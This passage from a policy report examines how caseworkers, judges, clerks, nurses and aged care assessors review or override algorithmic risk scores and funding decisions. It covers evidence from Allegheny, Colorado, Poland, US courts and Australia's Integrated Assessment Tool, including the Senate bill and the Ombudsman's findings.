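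With the number of investigations held constant, workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap by about 6 points instead of 11. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges widened a racial gap by overriding lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that Allegheny's workers responded to scores differently by race. The gap narrowed because of the other facts the workers considered, which fits what workers told Cheng's team about judging each case as a whole.

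Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with a tool acting alone is purely theoretical, since the county never meant to use it that way. They compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap fell by about 3 points from about 11, mainly among the high-risk reports for which investigation became the default. Two of the three helped develop the tool.

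Fogliato and colleagues had found no change in the gap after the tool's introduction, but their data ended in 2017 and covered fewer reports. A 3-point drop could also go undetected in a smaller sample.

Decisions by workers who had the tool may have been less unequal than both the tool's own choices and the decisions of workers without it. But the gap could have narrowed because the county overlooked children in danger or investigated more families needlessly. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also looked at later removals from home, and concluded that both missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common for Black and white children alike.

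### A randomised trial in Colorado

Researchers in Allegheny had to rely on a fault and a change of policy. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home; for the rest, no score was shown.

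The teams were free to ignore the score, and they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state to measure an outcome that did not depend on the agency's decisions.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 13 per 100 children, compared with 17), a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by more than half, but the researchers had not planned that test.

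The agency achieved this without doing more investigations, and the teams did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better for other reasons. Because random assignment made the two groups equally at risk at the start, Grimon and Mills could compare the children whom teams decided not to investigate. These children later came to less harm when the score was available, though the evidence is also borderline. Among the children whom teams did investigate, the share found with an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

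The likely explanation is that the score summarised a family's history, which workers otherwise had to piece together from old records, while workers assessed the new allegation, which the model did not include. Workers knew about this omission from their training. One example was a child with no history and a low score but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate by law. Another was a child with a long history and a new report that did not describe abuse or neglect.

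Team notes partly support this explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Balakrishnan's participants likewise forecast better once they knew which data the algorithm used, because they could tell what their own knowledge added.

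The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills estimated the result of such decisions in four steps.

1. Rank the children who had no score available to their teams by their risk scores, and suppose that the tool would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the workers.
2. Where the tool and the workers agree, use what actually happened to the child.
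3. Where workers investigated and the tool would not have, assume in the tool's favour that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.
4. Where the tool would have investigated and workers did not, try a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

Even with these generous assumptions, the tool alone did no better than workers using it, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The difference is too small to rule out chance, but the estimate counts against the idea that the agency would have protected more children by making workers follow the score.

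Requiring teams to investigate all children with the highest scores also looked unlikely to help much. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, but only about 0.1 above average when teams could see it. Teams that could see the score were already investigating many of the children such a rule was meant to catch.

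The trial is weaker evidence on race because only about 4% of the children were Black, and some of the most striking results came from groups with little more than 20 Black children.

In Northampton County, unlike in Colorado, decisions moved towards the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial there with 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors received a score during investigations. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

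Because of a technical limitation, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see an algorithm's risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that teams with the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded over time. A score may change little even when workers have good information and full discretion.

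### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Poland introduced a profiling system in 2014 to determine what help each registered unemployed person could receive. A clerk at the local employment office filled in a 24-question computer questionnaire about the person's circumstances, such as age, education and experience, and their willingness to work. The software awarded points for the answers, combined them into measures of the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, and assigned one of three profiles.

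| Profile | People it was meant for | Help it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those expected to find work with little support | Mainly job placement, with advice or funding in justified cases |
| II | Those expected to need active support | The widest range, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs |
| III | Those considered furthest from work | Mainly special programmes, social integration schemes and services from outside contractors |

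A wrong profile could therefore exclude someone from the help they needed. Suppose a woman has been out of work for six years while caring for her mother, who has just died, and she now wants to take a bookkeeping course. If the software puts her in profile III because of her long absence from work, she may lose access to ordinary training, even though the clerk who meets her can see that she is ready to start.

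Unemployment service clerks could change a profile and record a reason, and reportedly did so for about 0.6% of profiles. In Allegheny, child protection workers and supervisors declined to follow about a third of the mandatory flags displayed to them.

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why Polish clerks were reluctant to override a profiling algorithm despite being critical of it. They attribute the reluctance partly to ambiguous national policy and electronic surveillance. An override leaves a record that someone may later question, so when the rules are unclear, clerks have a good reason to accept the computer's profile.

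What clerks could do also depended on working conditions in their office and on the managers between them and national policy. A manager who treats overrides as ordinary professional judgment will probably see more of them than one who treats them as mistakes to explain. A clerk with a queue of people waiting has little time to build a case for a change.

Clerks also differed in how much they saw the decision as their own responsibility, and some worked around the system without openly correcting it. The woman's clerk, for instance, could phrase a question so that her answer led to profile II. The woman would then get her course, and the records would show that the clerk had accepted the computer's decision. The 0.6% therefore probably understates how often clerks influenced the outcome, but it doesn't show by how much.

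Workarounds can help one person while making the system look more accurate than it is. They also depend on the clerk's sympathy. An operator bias that would be visible in a list of overrides can go unnoticed when it affects how a clerk asks questions instead.

Poland's government abolished the profiling system in 2019 for reasons beyond low override rates. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament had to specify in a statute which data the profiling used, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. This legal defect would have existed even if clerks had corrected every wrong profile. The state audit office had also criticised profiling as ineffective.

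### Reading an override rate

In a hypothetical example, four employment offices each assign 10,000 profiles, and the clerks at each office openly change 100 of them. For simplicity, all the changes are correct.

| Office | Wrong profiles before review | Wrong profiles that clerks recognise | Openly changed | Avoided by altering answers | Wrong profiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
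| Cowed staff | 1,500 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Uninformed staff | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Staff who use workarounds | 1,500 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 500 |

All four offices report an override rate of 1%. The first needs little improvement. Clerks in the second recognise most of the errors but are afraid to correct them, so training them to spot errors would achieve little. Clerks in the third don't know which profiles are wrong, so permission to override wouldn't help much. The fourth helps many people but hides the system's faults from anyone who could fix them.

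A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm.

To tell the offices apart, an agency first has to know how many of the accepted profiles are wrong. It could draw 200 of them at random from each office and have experienced staff reassess each person with full access to the facts. They would find, on average, less than one error in the first office, about 28 in both the second and the third, and about 10 in the fourth. The staff would have to interview each person again, because checking the computer's arithmetic would not reveal an answer that a clerk had altered.

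The sample cannot distinguish staff who are afraid to override the computer from staff who lack the information to know when they should. To tell them apart, the agency could ask clerks to record the profile they think is correct before they see the computer's. Clerks in the second office would disagree with the computer about 1,000 times but change only 100 profiles, while those in the third would rarely disagree. Frightened clerks may still hide their opinions, so their managers should not be able to see who wrote what. Records of the override requests that managers refused, the time spent on each case and the files opened would also help.

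A log of the answers clerks changed before the software assigned a profile would show some workarounds, but not those in which clerks asked a question differently. Comparing how often clerks make changes in offices with similar clients could show the influence of managers. The Polish labour ministry analysed the reasons for profile changes in 2014, but such an analysis cannot identify errors that clerks noticed and did not correct.

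Allegheny had the most useful records because they included both the score each worker saw and the score the tool should have shown. Researchers could check whether workers departed from the tool more often when its score was wrong, which can't be determined from a single override rate.

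## Interviews, observation and surveys of frontline workers

Call workers in Allegheny often departed from their tool's score when it was wrong, but statistics on their decisions cannot show how they made those decisions or when they accepted a score they thought was wrong. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the office for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. They also watched the call workers take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions.

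The workers had information about families that the tool's scores did not reflect. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from a father's record, but the call worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, and every report could raise the score. These observations support earlier researchers' guess that workers caught the county's faulty scores by checking them against such information.

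### Guessing how the tool works

Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool produced a score, although many had used it for years. The training they remembered covered how to run the tool but not what went into it. The county publishes detailed documentation online, but it told its staff little because the designers feared that workers would alter the inputs to get the score they wanted.

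So the workers experimented by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, and by running it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. This taught them a fair amount but left some of them confused. One supervisor ran the tool repeatedly on the same family and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

| What workers believed | How the tool worked |
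|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They do |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely true |
| More people in a report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but extra children lower it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The tool stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The current allegation makes little difference (some workers) | The tool has used broad types of allegation since 2018 |

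Workers relied on these beliefs to decide whether a score was too high. A worker who thinks a family's four children have inflated its score will discount the score, even though the children lowered it.

Withholding the formula from staff did not entirely prevent manipulation either. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" in the form if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. More workers might have done this if they had known the formula, so the county's fear was reasonable. But several workers said they would have paid more attention to the score, or used it better, if they had understood it.

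### What caseworkers say when they see a score

People who describe their decisions afterwards may make them sound more orderly than they were. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect, averaging about 12 minutes on each. The meetings were part of a separate trial from Grimon and Mills's. Only some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years, and they looked at it after discussing the case.

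When a very high or very low score matched the team's view, someone said so and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a caseworker questioning a score that agreed with the team. Mid-range scores annoyed people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Allegheny's workers also had trouble interpreting scores from about 10 to 14, and generally disregarded them.

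The Douglas County screen also displayed the predicted removal rate at each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have decided what level of risk justified an investigation and compared the rate for a middling score with that level, but none did, perhaps because the score was much more prominent on the screen.

When a score conflicted with the team's judgment, caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns behind the score were old and the agency had already looked into them.

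Much of this criticism was fair. The caseworkers had been told in their three-hour training that the tool used historical data and ignored the current report. They sometimes got the details wrong. For example, one thought a family had a low score because its only past offence was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

The same limitations apply to scores that match the team's judgment. A score of 19 that appears to confirm a decision to investigate may also rest on events from years ago, in which case it adds little to what the caseworkers have already read in the file. They might do better to ask what the score is based on whether or not it matches their judgment.

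A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to take another look at ambiguous injuries. In the other, a team that had decided against opening a new investigation into alleged sexual abuse saw a score of 20 and contacted the colleagues already dealing with the child. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could plausibly be associated with odds of investigation anywhere from 60% lower to 80% higher.

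The caseworkers consulted the score as instructed and did not treat it as a threat to their authority, so none of this amounted to principled resistance. They knew that researchers were recording them, though, and the tool was new. The transcripts also end before anyone knew what happened to the children, so they can't show whether the teams were right to stick to their decisions.

The Douglas County teams held on to their first answers much more firmly than Agudo's participants did. The teams had far more information and had just reached a decision by discussing it together.

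### Pressure not to disagree too often

In Allegheny, staff followed some scores for reasons unrelated to trust in the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory flags. Nobody had told the workers what override rate was acceptable, but several thought they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one supervisor said. Some staff admitted that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment.

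This resembles the model in which a worker has a limited number of overrides, except that Allegheny's workers did not know the limit. In a benefits office run this way, the claimant with the renamed employer might lose her payments because her caseworker had already cleared many flags that month. If managers count overrides, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests, staff who know about the count and fear it may change their decisions to produce a safer number. The count would then be of little use for checking whether they review cases properly.

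Workers also had to explain in writing why they overrode a mandatory flag, but not why they accepted one. The tool's designers wanted this requirement to make workers reflect, but workers found it tedious and saw no value in it. Kawakami and colleagues think some workers accepted flags partly to avoid writing an explanation. The explanations were also supposed to alert the county to faulty scores, but some workers got no reply and others got a defence of the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one said. Several stopped sending feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

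The caseworkers who carried out the investigations, however, complained about unnecessary ones, and they could not see the scores that had prompted them. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Caseload therefore discouraged investigations and the monitoring of overrides encouraged them, whether or not the child was safe. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of other tools at a child welfare agency, makes the broader point that time, resources and organisational pressure largely determine how workers make such decisions.

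Workers' accounts of their own independence need checking. One call worker told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same worker see a high score and switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one, although the score was too low to trigger a mandatory flag. "I have to recommend it," the worker explained. The interviews suggest that staff felt watched, but they are weaker evidence that managers would have punished them, since nobody described a penalty for overriding the score too often.

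### Judges on blame and lack of time

Albright inferred from Kentucky's bail decisions that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Judges elsewhere have openly described this protection. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, or 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban US courts, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours.

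One judge said he sometimes used a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up. Judges in another county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making decisions that would put them in the next day's paper. They worried about releasing someone who went on to hurt people, and Esthappan found no similar public accountability for judges who detained low-risk defendants. When a score was politically awkward, judges announced that they were ruling "despite" it and gave their own reasons.

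Scores also saved time. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and one judge found the score most useful when he had run into court without reading the file. One of Allegheny's call workers tended to follow the tool more when in a hurry. If this is common, it would weaken human review as a safeguard, because people rely on the score most when they know least about the case and are least able to spot a mistake in the score.

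A third judge said she ignored scores that she thought misrepresented the danger, such as a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he was accused of carrying a gun with an extended magazine. Her conduct matched her account in this respect, but neither case shows that her judgment of risk was better than the tool's scores.

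### Apparent overrides with other explanations

A judge may depart from a recommendation without knowing that it exists. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

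The tool calculates a person's risk of reconviction, but after years of public opposition the commission stopped it from showing judges the score. If the risk is low or high, the tool instead prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form to suggest that the judge order a background report. Judges already had habits about ordering these reports, and many found them unhelpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail.

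Several judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the six months of training that the commission planned.

Unlike Dietvorst's participants, most of these judges had never seen their tool make an error. A small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. Pruss therefore blames the tool's design, local habits and poor communication more than distrust of algorithms. Her sample was small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part, but those who did probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

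Virginia judges who passed over a recommendation for alternative punishment may have had no alternative to offer. In a survey reported in *Judging Risk*, a strong majority of the state's judges said their areas lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Court records don't distinguish a judge who rejected the recommendation from one who agreed with it but had no treatment programme to send the defendant to. The survey doesn't show how many of the apparent overrides were due to a lack of alternatives.

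Workers also resist tools without openly disagreeing with them. For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Police officers and legal professionals feared that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers monitor them. Some stalled, and some made the data less usable. Lee and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that discretion moved to parts of the organisation where it was less visible and less accountable.

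Some employment clerks in Poland worked around their profiling system without openly correcting it. Pruss found that fear of deskilling and monitoring was a weaker explanation for judges' resistance in Pennsylvania, where the tool did not monitor their work.

### Surveys of nurses

Thirteen interviews can reveal a common problem but are too few to show how common it is. If a pressure affects a fifth of a large workforce, there is about a 95% chance that 13 randomly chosen workers will include at least one who has felt it. But if four of the 13 describe it, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 61%. Interviewees are also rarely a random sample, which adds to the uncertainty. A larger survey is needed to estimate how many workers lack the power to change an output.

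National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. In workplaces with software that rates things like pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% of nurses said they could not change the ratings. Where software predicted a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not modify the score to reflect their own judgment.

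A nurse who cannot change a wrong pain score may still be able to change the patient's care, for example by calling a doctor. She can do less if the score decides how many staff are on the ward. Half of the respondents said their employers used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said their own assessments did not match the computer's, though the union did not report how often this happened or which assessments were right.

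The union has an interest in these results. It bargains with hospitals over AI, and when it announced the results it called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union's campaign against presenting AI as a solution to nursing shortages. Members who had bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the union announced the figures without a response rate. The figures are good evidence that many nurses say they cannot change automated ratings, but weak evidence that 40% of American nurses cannot.

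Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center needed a doctor's approval to question a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rule may be reasonable, since a doctor might catch a nurse's mistake, but a nurse who has the facts and understands the program's error can still have to wait if the doctor is busy.

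Surveys from 2026 provide less direct evidence about authority. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents described behavioural tracking at work. If nurses think the same systems record how they respond to alerts, they may, like Allegheny's workers, hesitate to reject one.

Many of the roughly 480 Massachusetts nurses in a survey reported by Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026) said they were unprepared for the AI tools they had to use. The results came out while nurses were lobbying for staffing limits, but McKinsey, a consultancy with different interests, found something similar. In its *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, 42% of the American nurses surveyed chose transparency about how AI makes decisions as one of the things that would most ease their concerns, and 39% chose better education and training.

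All of these surveys are about nurses, who have the backing of a licence, a profession and often a union. A benefits caseworker or an insurer's claims reviewer may find it harder to challenge a system, but these surveys can't show how much harder.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She has asked not to work a particular night, but the hospital's AI scheduling system assigns her the shift anyway. She spends the week looking for someone on staff with the power to override it, finds nobody, and arrives for work at 7 p.m.

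## Inquiries and lawsuits where staff could not correct the system

Assessors in Australia's aged care system have a problem like that nurse's, but they know the limits of their authority. Since 1 November 2025, the government has told them they may not override the computer's decision about how much home care an older person receives. Few other cases of limited authority are as well documented, because senators have questioned officials about the rule, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about federal agencies) has reported on it, and the responsible department has had to release some of its internal papers.

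### What assessors enter and what the algorithm calculates

Older Australians who want publicly funded help at home, such as help with showering, cleaning or nursing, first need an assessment. A trained assessor visits or phones to ask about their health, mobility and circumstances. Officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs and that assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

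The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form linked to an algorithm. The form contains 11 clinically validated questionnaires on topics such as memory, depression and incontinence, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's condition.

The department's internal papers describe a calculation in three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how far their existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that make someone harder to support than other people with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme, a place in a separate Commonwealth programme, or a refusal of ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, the department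 insists that none of this is artificial intelligence, because the algorithm follows rules set out in legislation.

An official called an assessment delegate then makes the legal decision. At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment" who makes sure the assessor has filled in the form properly. According to Atkinson, the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

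Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Atkinson said the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease manages at home because his wife lifts him, and she tells the assessor that she is having back surgery next month. If the form has no box for that, the assessor can write it down and plan around it, but her note will not change the funding level. The assessor has noticed the problem, has the facts and has judged them correctly. The review fails at the fourth step, because the organisation does not let her change the result.

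### How the promised override disappeared

Assessors had expected to be able to change the tool's results. Officials told the senators that the override existed in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. HelloCare reports that a workforce guide dated May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust results.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, show that officials settled a list of points on the override in mid-October 2025. They noted that delegates must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules. A new edition of the assessors' manual, due for release on 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. According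 to the covering email, assessors should not use the override to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of Support at Home.

The department said publicly that it was "clarifying" when assessors could override the algorithm, but its own list of likely questions included "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors still use their judgment when they complete the form, and that the algorithm is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Another answer was that assessors could not override the algorithm for First Nations people and should instead consider culturally appropriate questionnaires.

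The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it for the permitted programmes, but they had to give a reason each time they used it. The department planned to monitor its use regularly and to raise uses that broke the guidance with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The employers had large contracts at stake, as the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts the five-year assessment contracts at A$1.5 billion.

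It is less clear who made the decision and when. The Medical Republic reports that senators heard the decision was made before the 2024–25 budget, and Greg Pugh, a senior official, would say only that it was "made by government". If the budget date is right, the government had decided to remove the override about a year before the department issued guidance that still allowed it. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that it also emerged in Senate hearings that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates first.

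The department told assessment organisations that it was acting on "clear legal guidance". Outsiders cannot check that guidance because the department withheld passages of the released papers as legally privileged. The Ombudsman later agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. But the government was responsible for that law and could have proposed one that allowed an override.

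### What the trials had tested

The 22,000 assessments come from a three-month national trial that began in April 2023. The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry's review, which is among the released papers, does not support using the algorithm without an override.

The consultants assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding. They also considered it important that the department could leave the final decision to a person, and their review did not cover whether the algorithm could replace that person. At that stage, they understood that the department would first test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how much responsibility a human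 would keep.

The trial produced little data on some conditions. Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with under 3% of participants, or fewer than about 660 people each. The consultants thought this was probably because most participants did not need them. Assessors also used the memory tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

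The department later drew on more data, using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the algorithm. But HelloCare reports evidence to the Senate that nobody had trialled the final version before it went live. Both claims can be true because the department tested the questions on many people and used their answers to build and revise the algorithm, which is different from checking the finished algorithm's funding decisions.

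Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. They can, but independent errors in a total can also partly cancel out. The cut-offs between funding levels are a bigger worry, because one wrong answer may move a person to a lower level. Open Forum's stronger point is that no study has compared the assessment results with the services people went on to need, so it is difficult to say how good the algorithm is.

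### Complaints and reviews

Many of the complaints that reached Parliament concerned motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within months. In *Senate Speech* (Scarr), an opposition senator raised the case of someone with the disease who had asked for more support. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to identify these rapidly worsening cases as urgent. In early June 2026 the government gave people with the disease their own priority pathway.

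Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The Older Persons Advocacy Network counted hundreds of complaints. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, so someone independent should check their examples. The motor neurone disease cases are more persuasive because the government changed its process in response to them.

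A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Between November 2025 and about the start of June 2026, the department received 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Even spread over the full seven months, that is about 141 a month, ten times the 2024–25 average of 14.

A new law, new charges and heavy press coverage all gave people reasons to ask for a review, so the increase does not mean that errors became ten times as common. The total is still small compared with the number of assessments, and the government has cited the low review rate as a sign that the tool works. Critics quoted by HelloCare reply that older people and their families find the process unfamiliar and hard to use. An appeal rate counts only the people who noticed an error and were able to pursue it, so a low one is ambiguous for much the same reason as a low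 override rate.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. Liao gives outcomes for 541 of them.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 22% of the finalised decisions, or 59% of the 224 that they are known to have either changed or affirmed. At an earlier hearing, officials had reported changes in 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. People who ask for a review and persist probably have stronger cases than those who never ask, so the 59% figure may overstate how often the tool is wrong overall. The 215 withdrawals could include people who gave up and people who got what they wanted in some other way.

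It is also unclear what a review can correct. If the rules bind the reviewer as tightly as the department believes they bind the delegate, she can change a level that resulted from a wrong answer, but not an unsuitable level that resulted from correct answers. The man with Parkinson's disease would then lose his review, because every answer on his form was true.

Some assessors apparently adjust the inputs to get clients better results. HelloCare (2026) quotes Facebook group posts in which someone who works as both assessor and delegate described doing this, and complained that some colleagues' answers were not "clinically accurate" and that this affected the outcome. This is one anonymous account, but it matches what researchers found among Poland's employment clerks. The practice would also undermine the government's main safeguard, which depends on honest answers.

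### The government's case

The government removed the override to make decisions more consistent. Pugh told the senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20% to 25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He also cited the A$4 billion that had built up unspent in people's packages as evidence that some people had received more than they needed.

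The regional gap is a serious argument. Differences in age and health between regions are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, and if the budget is limited, generous decisions in one place can mean longer waits in another. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave funds unspent when they cannot find a care worker. American court records give the government some further support, since judges used their discretion in ways that widened racial disparities.

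There were also practical reasons not to add another human step. The National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, argued in July 2026 that a general override would lengthen waits for care by about five months and cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion. Egan (2026) calls both figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

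Two people with the same answers now get the same level wherever they live, but this does not show that the algorithm classifies people well, because the level can be wrong for both. To check its accuracy, the department could have recorded assessors' own answers and had clinicians reassess a sample. Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

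### The Senate bill and the Ombudsman's report

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against it. The opposition health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced the bill, and the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. It would let assessors replace a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

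According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors raise a level that was too low but not reduce one that was too high. This would protect people from the more dangerous error, a level set too low, but every override would add to spending. It would also bring back some of the variation between assessors that the government wanted to end, because some will use the power more readily than others.

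On the morning of the vote, Rae promised a narrower solution that would let delegates refer a case to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to help only the few people whose needs the tool captured poorly. Delegates could already send a form back to the assessor if they found errors in it.

Returning the form helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box. The referral route could help the man with Parkinson's disease, but only if his delegate is willing to refer him and someone who has never met him agrees. Ruston objected that only legislation would guarantee a human review.

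The Ombudsman's investigation began in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight essential to protect older people. The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the department had not adequately explained to the public how answers in an assessment produced the result. The Ombudsman concluded that the tool was a "technological black box" without more openness.

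An official in the department had anticipated this criticism. In an email of October 2025, the official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the rules left out the equations for the third layer of the calculation after setting out the first two. The department had therefore chosen not to publish all of a method that was simple enough to explain. It released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

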